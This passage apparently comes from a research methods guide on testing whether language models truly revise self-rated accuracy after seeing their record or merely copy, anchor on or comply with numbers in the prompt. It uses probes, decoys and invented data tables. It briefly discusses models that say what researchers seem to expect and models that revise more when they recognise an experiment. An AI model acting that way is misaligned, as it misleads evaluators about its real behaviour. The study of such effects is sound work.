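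Tools that translate activations into words don't solve this problem yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change another model's behaviour. They then let it use one of three such tools, but none improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. One tool's descriptions included such a claim in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. A description such as "low accuracy, 60%" would fit both a model learning from its record and one copying a number from it.

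### The rating question changes the state it measures

If a rating reflects a state that already exists inside the model, we should be able to find that state before anyone asks about it. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in the eight small open models whose ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity drifted over ten-turn conversations. For each of these four states, they built a linear probe, which scores how far the model's activations point in a given direction. To find the direction for happiness, they told the model to be happy or sad while it answered neutral questions, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases, adjusted for how much the activations varied.

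The probes seem to measure the qualities they are meant to measure. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, another model could usually identify which of two replies expressed more of the corresponding quality, with accuracy between 63% and 97% and a median of 82%.

They then compared each rating with the probe's output over the model's previous reply, before it saw the rating question, and with the probe's output just before it answered. Where ratings and probe output were positively related, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it.

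Asking the rating question also changed the probe's reading. The reading at the start of the model's answer differed from the reading at the start of its next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply caused an equally large shift, so the shift has little to do with asking about feelings. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when one of the readings came after the rating question.

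The ratings were, however, somewhat related to the models' internal states. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and quality. But the ratings were not very specific, since the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better on this test.

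The stronger relationship after the question may partly be an artefact. The probe reads the same activations that produce the rating, so it may detect the number the model is about to give. A probe built from ordinary replies may also work differently just before a one-digit answer. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording per question, didn't let the models reason first, and studied feelings rather than accuracy, so their figures may not apply to ratings of accuracy.

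A model can also believe it is about 70% accurate without storing that opinion, if it works out the figure from its record whenever someone asks and acts accordingly. A weak relationship before the question is therefore a bigger problem for researchers measuring a model's current state than for those who want to know how it would answer and act.

The first question is still a problem for before-and-after designs because it may change how the model responds to the data. The difference between the two ratings then combines the effect of the data with the effect of having been asked. In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon addressed this by adding groups that skip the first measurement. A self-rating experiment with this design has four groups. Suppose their average final ratings are as follows.

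| | Model gave a first rating | Model gave no first rating |
|---|---|---|
| Saw its record | 72% | 68% |
| Saw no data | 80% | 79% |

The record lowered the final rating by 8 points in models that had already rated themselves and by 11 points in models that hadn't. Giving a first rating therefore reduced the response to the record by 3 points, perhaps because the models anchored on their earlier answer. A researcher with only the left column would have estimated the record's effect at 8 points and might have concluded that models give their own results too little weight.

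A researcher with access to the activations can also use a probe for expected success after the model has seen its record but before the second rating question, and compare the reading with one from the same point in a run with different text of equal length. A difference would mean that the record had affected the model before anyone asked for a new rating. The researcher would first need to validate the probe against the model's forecasts and actual results. The test also needs decoys, since an irrelevant figure such as 60% could shift the probe reading too.

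## What each pattern of results implies

The table below lists what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole revision. In each case, the model first rates its accuracy at 80% and then sees a lower reference value. The opposed-direction test uses a reference value, such as an error rate, that should move the rating one way if the model treats it as evidence and the other way if the model copies it.

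| Explanation | Sample size | Shifted value | Decoy value | Borrowed record | Opposed direction | Second scale | Decisions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted update | Larger move with more data | Follows by the warranted share | No move | Smaller move than for own record | Follows the evidence | Matches the new rating | Change if the stakes suit the revision | Full return |
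| Number copying | No difference | Follows fully | Full move, unless the number looks irrelevant | Same move as for own record | Follows the number | No change | No change | Uninformative |
| Anchoring | Little difference | Follows partly | Partial move | Similar move | Drawn toward the number | Matches the new rating | May change | Partial return |
| Compliance | Little difference | Follows if a change seems expected | No move | Depends on the wording | Follows the expected direction | Depends on the wording | Mostly no change | Full return |
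| Scale shift | Little difference | May follow | No move | Similar move | Follows the evidence | No change | No change | May persist |
| Chance variation | No difference | No difference | No consistent move | No consistent move | No consistent direction | Unrelated | Unrelated | No consistent move |

Only a warranted update predicts that the rating will move clearly further when the same 60% comes from more questions. An identical rating after 6 of 10 and after 120 of 200 is therefore the strongest evidence against a warranted update. The exception is a model that holds its first rating so loosely that even 10 questions outweigh it, but repeated first ratings should then vary widely. A rating that moves further with the larger sample is weaker evidence in favor, because a model can read the sample size and still give it the wrong weight. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), a study of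 financial advice from language models, makes a similar point about notes on the reliability of a client's answers. A model's response to such a note shows that it has read the note, but not how it turns the client's attitude into advice.

If a model is copying the reference number, its rating should move toward that number, whatever the number means. The strongest evidence against copying is a rating that moves away from the number, such as one that rises from 60% when the prompt reports that the model got 30% of the questions wrong. If the model then answers exactly 70%, it may still have subtracted 30 from 100 and copied the result.

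A low rate of exact matches is much weaker evidence against copying. In one part of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, the problems contained counts instead of percentages, and four models answered on scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. None of their estimates repeated a number from the problem. But the smallest count was 22, so no valid answer could have matched any of the counts.

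Anchoring is hard to distinguish from a warranted update using second scales and decisions, because both change the model's estimate as well as the number it reports. The decoy test is more useful. If 60 has no effect when it describes the size of a survey batch, and the model is unsure enough of its own accuracy for a number to influence it, anchoring probably explains little of the revision.

A researcher can test for compliance by stating an expectation that conflicts with the evidence. Suppose the researcher tells the model that most models lower their rating, and shows it a record of 190 correct out of 200. If the rating rises from 80% to about 94%, as the evidence warrants, compliance can't be the main cause.

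A scale shift doesn't change the model's predictions, so the best evidence against a scale shift is an error forecast that rises with the revision, such as from 10 in 50 questions to 15. The second scale can also be a different kind of rating. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, ability, confidence and other qualities from 1 to 10. The models rated their confidence last so that it couldn't influence the other ratings. In most settings, effort and ability ratings predicted failure at least as well as confidence ratings did. If a model's confidence falls after it sees its record, but its ability rating and error forecast stay the same, it has probably copied the number or changed how it uses the confidence scale.

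If the ratings varied only by chance, they would not differ consistently between randomly assigned records. A clear gap between the average ratings after a record of 8 of 20 and after one of 16 of 20 therefore rules out chance as the whole explanation.

Updating, copying and anchoring should all leave the rating between 80% and the reference value, so none of them easily explains a model that is shown 60% and answers 45%. Such a model may be reacting to the criticism itself. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B overreacted mostly to advice that disagreed with it. Its changes also didn't follow Bayes' rule, which requires the largest changes at intermediate levels of confidence.

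### An invented data set

The data in this example are invented. Four models each start with a rating of 80%, held as firmly as if it came from 20 past questions. In separate conversations, each model sees records of 6 of 10, 120 of 200, and 80 of 200 correct, and a decoy value of 60. The table gives the revised rating in percent, followed by the update weight.

| Model | 6 of 10 | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 | Decoy of 60 |
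|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updater | 73 (0.35) | 62 (0.90) | 44 (0.90) | 80 (0) |
| Copier | 60 (1) | 60 (1) | 40 (1) | 60 (1) |
| Anchored at half weight | 70 (0.50) | 70 (0.50) | 60 (0.50) | 70 (0.50) |
| Compliant model | 60 (1) | 60 (1) | 40 (1) | 80 (0) |

The updater's update weight after 6 of 10 is (73 − 80)/(60 − 80) = 0.35. The exact warranted weights are 0.33 for 10 questions and 0.91 for 200, and the calculated weights differ slightly from these because the ratings are rounded. The updater is the only model whose weight depends on the length of the record.

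The next table shows which condition best separates each pair.

| Pair | Best condition | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Updater and copier | Decoy of 60 | 80 and 60 |
| Updater and anchored model | 80 of 200 | 44 and 60 |
| Updater and compliant model | 6 of 10 | 73 and 60 |
| Copier and anchored model | 80 of 200 | 40 and 60 |
| Copier and compliant model | Decoy of 60 | 60 and 80 |
| Anchored and compliant model | 80 of 200 | 60 and 40 |

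An experiment that used only the record of 120 of 200 could barely distinguish the updater, the copier and the compliant model, which would answer 62%, 60% and 60%. Together, the short record and the decoy separate all six pairs of models, each by at least 10 points in one of the two conditions. The short record alone isn't enough, because the updater's 73% is close to the anchored model's 70%. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, a difference between two averages has to exceed about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

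A model that copies any figure about its accuracy but ignores irrelevant numbers would give the same four ratings as the compliant model. To tell them apart, the researcher can tell the model that most models lower their rating, without showing it any figure. The compliant model should then lower its rating, while the selective copier should keep its rating the same because it has no figure to copy.

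### Mixed results

Real models will rarely match one of these four patterns exactly. A model may weigh its record properly and still report a value closer to the reference number than the record warrants.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separates copying from comprehension in agents built on small language models. When an agent's tool call fails, the call and the error message both stay in its transcript. The study measured how the presence of the call, followed by a neutral response, affected the chance that the agent would write the same call again, and then how much the error message added. All six models became more likely to repeat a call after it failed. When the most probable next token was always selected, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call. The error message had a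 small effect, and its direction differed between test environments.

Decoys can be used to split a drop in self-ratings in a similar way. Suppose a model always answers halfway between the warranted rating and the number in the prompt. After a decoy of 60, it answers 70%. After 6 of 10, it answers (73.3 + 60)/2 = 66.7%. If the number has the same weight in both prompts, it accounts for 10 points of the 13.3-point drop from 80%, and the meaning of the record accounts for the remaining 3.3.

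Without the decoy, we could mistake the half-copying model for an updater with a loosely held first rating. If the updater treats its first rating as worth only 5 questions, both answer 66.7% after 6 of 10, since Bayes' rule gives (4 + 6)/(5 + 10). A long record doesn't help tell them apart, since after 120 of 200 the half-copying model answers 60.9% and the updater 60.5%. But after a record of 1 of 2, the half-copying model answers 63.6% and the updater 71.4%. As the record gets shorter, the weight the updater gives it falls toward 0, while the half-copying model always gives it a weight of at least 0.5.

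An average rating can also hide a mix of two responses. Suppose a model ignores a record of 6 of 10 and answers 80% in two thirds of runs, and copies the record's 60% in the rest. Its average rating is 73.3%, exactly the warranted figure, though no run gives that rating. Researchers should therefore look at the distribution of ratings before interpreting the mean.

People often respond to advice in this divided way. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalyzed three studies in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. In each study, the update weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu's model first estimates how likely a person is to decline the advice or adopt it completely:

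$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{e^{\beta_1 x}}{1 + e^{\beta_1 x} + e^{\beta_2 x}}, \qquad P(\text{adopt}) = \frac{e^{\beta_2 x}}{1 + e^{\beta_1 x} + e^{\beta_2 x}}$$

Here $x$ stands for features of the case, such as the distance between the advice and the first estimate, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fitted coefficients. The remaining probability is that of a compromise. A second step models the weights used in compromises with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. In one of the studies, people's preference for advice from algorithms showed up in how often they adopted it outright, not in how they averaged it with their own estimate.

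For self-ratings, $x$ could include the number of questions in the record. A model that updates its beliefs should give longer records more weight when it compromises between its original rating and the reference value. If the only effect of a longer record is that the model adopts the reference value outright more often, it is choosing between the two numbers instead of combining them. Ratings that move away from the reference value or past it need their own category because the Beta distribution can't represent them.

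A simpler estimate of the shares is often enough. In another invented example, a model sees a record of 6 of 10 in 100 runs, five on each of 20 question sets. It stays at 80% in 30 runs, answers 60% in 45, and gives ratings in between, averaging 73%, in the other 25. The overall average is 69.3%, which looks like anchoring at half weight. The estimated share of copying is 45%, and if the runs were independent, its 95% interval would be

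$$0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 35\% \text{ to } 55\%$$

Runs on the same question set tend to resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the interval widens to about 30% to 60%. Some runs may also have answered 60% without copying. If 5% of the no-data runs also answer 60%, a corrected estimate of the share that copied is (0.45 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 42%.

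A researcher may also want a single update weight for many runs. Averaging the individual weights is risky, because they become unstable when the reference value is close to the first rating. A model that rates itself at 62%, sees 60% and then answers 65% has a weight of −1.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) avoids this problem in its experiments on advice by fitting one weight to all rounds. If $r_0$ is the first estimate, $r_1$ the revised one and $x$ the advice, the fitted weight before any limits on its range is

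$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,(r_{1,i} - r_{0,i})}{\sum_i g_i^2}, \qquad g_i = x_i - r_{0,i}$$

so rounds with a large gap between the advice and the first estimate count for more. The study gets its uncertainty intervals by drawing 20,000 random samples of participants, keeping all of each participant's rounds together. With language models, the researcher would resample question sets instead.

As a check, the same study averages individual weights after dropping gaps of less than five units and limiting each weight to between 0 and 1. Those limits can make the number appear to have an effect when it has none, because random changes away from it count as 0 while random changes toward it still count as positive weights.

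A pooled weight can also hide the most informative result, which is the difference in weight between short and long records. For the updater in the invented data set, the weight is 0.35 for the short record and 0.90 for the long ones, but 0.81 when all three are pooled. It makes sense to fit a separate weight for each sample size.

The same applies to different kinds of question. When Kapetanovic and colleagues gave models a low prior score for the text they were grading, scores on the five-point scale fell by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers and only 0.05 for code reviews. Models differ in kind as well as degree, so an average over one that copies and one that ignores every number would describe neither. Bose dropped a plan to combine the size and direction of each psychological effect into one replication score because a single score similarly hid differences in the conditions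 under which each effect appeared.

### Errors of interpretation

A decoy can move a rating because the model reasonably takes it as a hint, so Kapetanovic and colleagues claim only that the models' judgments depended on prior scores presented as genuine, not that the models knowingly followed random numbers. In a self-rating experiment, an experimenter can check for this by telling the model in some runs that the decoy is random. If the decoy then shifts the rating by 2 points instead of 10, most of the original shift probably came from the model treating the number as a hint.

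The no-data runs need a similar note, because the note itself can change the answers. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a summary, a warning to disregard prior scores raised its average from 4.25 to 4.50 even when the prompt contained no prior score.

A first rating near the end of the scale leaves little room to move in one direction. If the data already include such ratings, the researcher can check whether the result holds for those nearer the middle. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for the drop in scores, which could have come from texts already close to the maximum of 5. They looked at 60 combinations of model and text that averaged at least 3.0 but below 4.5 without a prior score. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23 points.

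A revised rating can also be exactly right because the model copied it. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 academic subjects. When the prompt supplied the accuracy figures, all 18 models reported them perfectly. Three of the models also had to work out their accuracy from a list of answers, each correctly marked right or wrong. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1.1 percentage points per subject and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.5, but Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5. Qwen's perfect report of the supplied figures therefore showed little more than an ability to repeat them.

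Accuracy can improve for the wrong reason. When Yin and colleagues reversed 30% of the marks, GPT-5.5's average error rose to 28.5 points, as we would expect, but Qwen's fell to 11.4.

Yin and colleagues also separated errors in the overall level from errors in the differences between subjects. Without any history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by an average of 68 points. With this overall bias removed, the average error was only about 10 points. Telling a model like this its overall success rate could correct most of its error without teaching it anything about which subjects it finds hard. An accurate summary of past results also may not help with prediction. A separate test compared how well a model's success rate on four questions in a subject and its overall average predicted its results on the next four questions in that subject. The subject-specific rate predicted better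 in only two of six set-ups.

The problem is worst when the prompt contains the answer the researcher uses for scoring. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models look for errors in short essay passages, and the number in the prompt is also the target for their error count. A model could match the target by repeating the number, without finding any errors.

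Self-rating experiments can avoid such coincidences by using records for which the warranted rating and the copied rating clearly differ. If the first rating is worth $n_0$ questions and lies $|g|$ points from the reference value, the two predictions differ by at least $\delta$ points as long as the record contains no more than

$$n = n_0\left(\frac{|g|}{\delta} - 1\right)$$

questions. With a firmness of 20, a gap of 20 points and a required difference of 5 points, the limit is 60 questions. The warranted rating is then 65% and the copied rating 60%.

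Refusals can distort a comparison if they are more common in some conditions than in others. In one of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups of people who differed only in which painter they preferred. It refused in 14% of runs when the prompt presented this as a routine task, and in 24% when the prompt named the psychological study. For fictional groups formed by a coin toss, naming the study reduced refusals from 19% to 10%. The remaining answers therefore came from differently filtered samples. Bose almost missed this because the software initially recorded refusals as formatting errors, since it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

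To correct for refusals, evaluators can count them separately in each condition and calculate how much they could change the average rating. Suppose a model refuses to rate itself in 20% of runs after a poor record, and its ratings in the other runs average 65%. If every missing rating were 0%, the average would be 52%, and if every one were 100%, it would be 72%. If the no-data runs average 80% without refusals, the average is lower after a poor record even if every missing rating is counted as 100%.

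A model can also revise its rating more when it recognizes the experiment, and Bose's comparison of prompts that do and don't name the experiment measures this effect. If a rating falls by 18 points when the prompt announces a study of feedback but by 7 points in a routine report, 7 points is the better estimate for ordinary use. Placing the rating among other questions makes it harder for the model to recognize the experiment from the format of the routine version.

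A null result may only mean that the experiment was too small. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested whether anchoring decreases if models restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring decreased on all five questions, but the result just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057). A sign test, which considers only the direction of each change, could not have reached that level, because even when all five changes go in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063. With six questions, it would be 0.031.

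The same caution applies to a decoy that seems to have no effect. Suppose a decoy of 60 lowers the average rating by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a 6-point drop to a 4-point rise. A 6-point drop would mean an update weight of 0.30, so the experiment hasn't ruled out a substantial effect.

To claim that the pull is negligible, the researcher should first set a limit, such as a weight of 0.10, which is 2 points in this case. The 90% interval for the effect should then lie entirely between −2 and 2 points, which is equivalent to passing an equivalence test at the 5% level. Suppose the effect varies between question sets with a standard deviation of 5 points, and ratings within a set vary with a standard deviation of 9. If the true pull is zero, the researcher needs about 90 question sets, with 10 runs per condition in each, to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

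In tests of how well models predict their own behavior, a null result can also mean that the measured behavior was too noisy or too uniform for even a perfect predictor to do well. *Strangers to Themselves* therefore excludes such cases.

### What a published claim can say

The table gives suitable wording for each level of evidence. Each row assumes the researcher also has the evidence in the rows above it.

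| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A rating before and after the record | "The model gave a lower rating after it saw its record." |
| A larger change than in no-data runs, and different ratings after randomly assigned success rates | "The success rate in the prompt changed the rating." |
| Little or no effect of matched decoys, and a larger move after longer records | "The model treated the success rate as evidence and gave more weight to longer records." |
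| Ratings close to the warranted figures for a plausible range of firmness | "The size of the revision is consistent with Bayes' rule if the first rating was worth 10 to 40 questions." |
| Matching changes in forecasts and decisions that decoys do not produce | "The model revised its estimate of its accuracy, and the revision carried over to its forecasts and decisions." |
| Better predictions of its own results than a second model makes from the same record | "The model also used information about itself that the record did not contain." |

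A claim that the model copied the number needs evidence too. A rating of 60% after a success rate of 60% shows only that the two matched. The claim is justified if the model gives that figure much more often than in the no-data runs, gives it after both short and long records, and doesn't change its forecasts.

Saying that a rating moved too far requires more assumptions than saying that it moved. *Same Person, Different Advice* measures how much the models' advice changed without relying on any standard of good advice, but its claim that the changes were excessive holds only under five stated assumptions. One is that the correlation between a client's repeated answers measures how reliable those answers are. For self-ratings, a similar list would include assumptions about how firm the first rating was, how independent the questions in the record are, and how similar they are to the questions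 the model is rating itself on. If a plausible change to one of these assumptions would make the revision reasonable, researchers who call it excessive should report that.

The wording of a claim should also reflect the size and certainty of the effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes its result on restating numbers as "directional rather than established". If an effect is statistically significant but smaller than the limit set in advance, the claim should be about its direction, not its practical importance.

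A large number of responses doesn't justify a claim about models in general. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores, but they calculated their uncertainty from the 20 texts and limited their conclusions to those texts and the eight models they tested. A claim about self-ratings should likewise name the models, kinds of question and prompts it covers.

Researchers can write that a model "revised its belief" if they define the term by the model's later predictions and actions. Claims about introspection need separate evidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed that ratings of effort and ability help predict failure, but left open whether the models monitor themselves.
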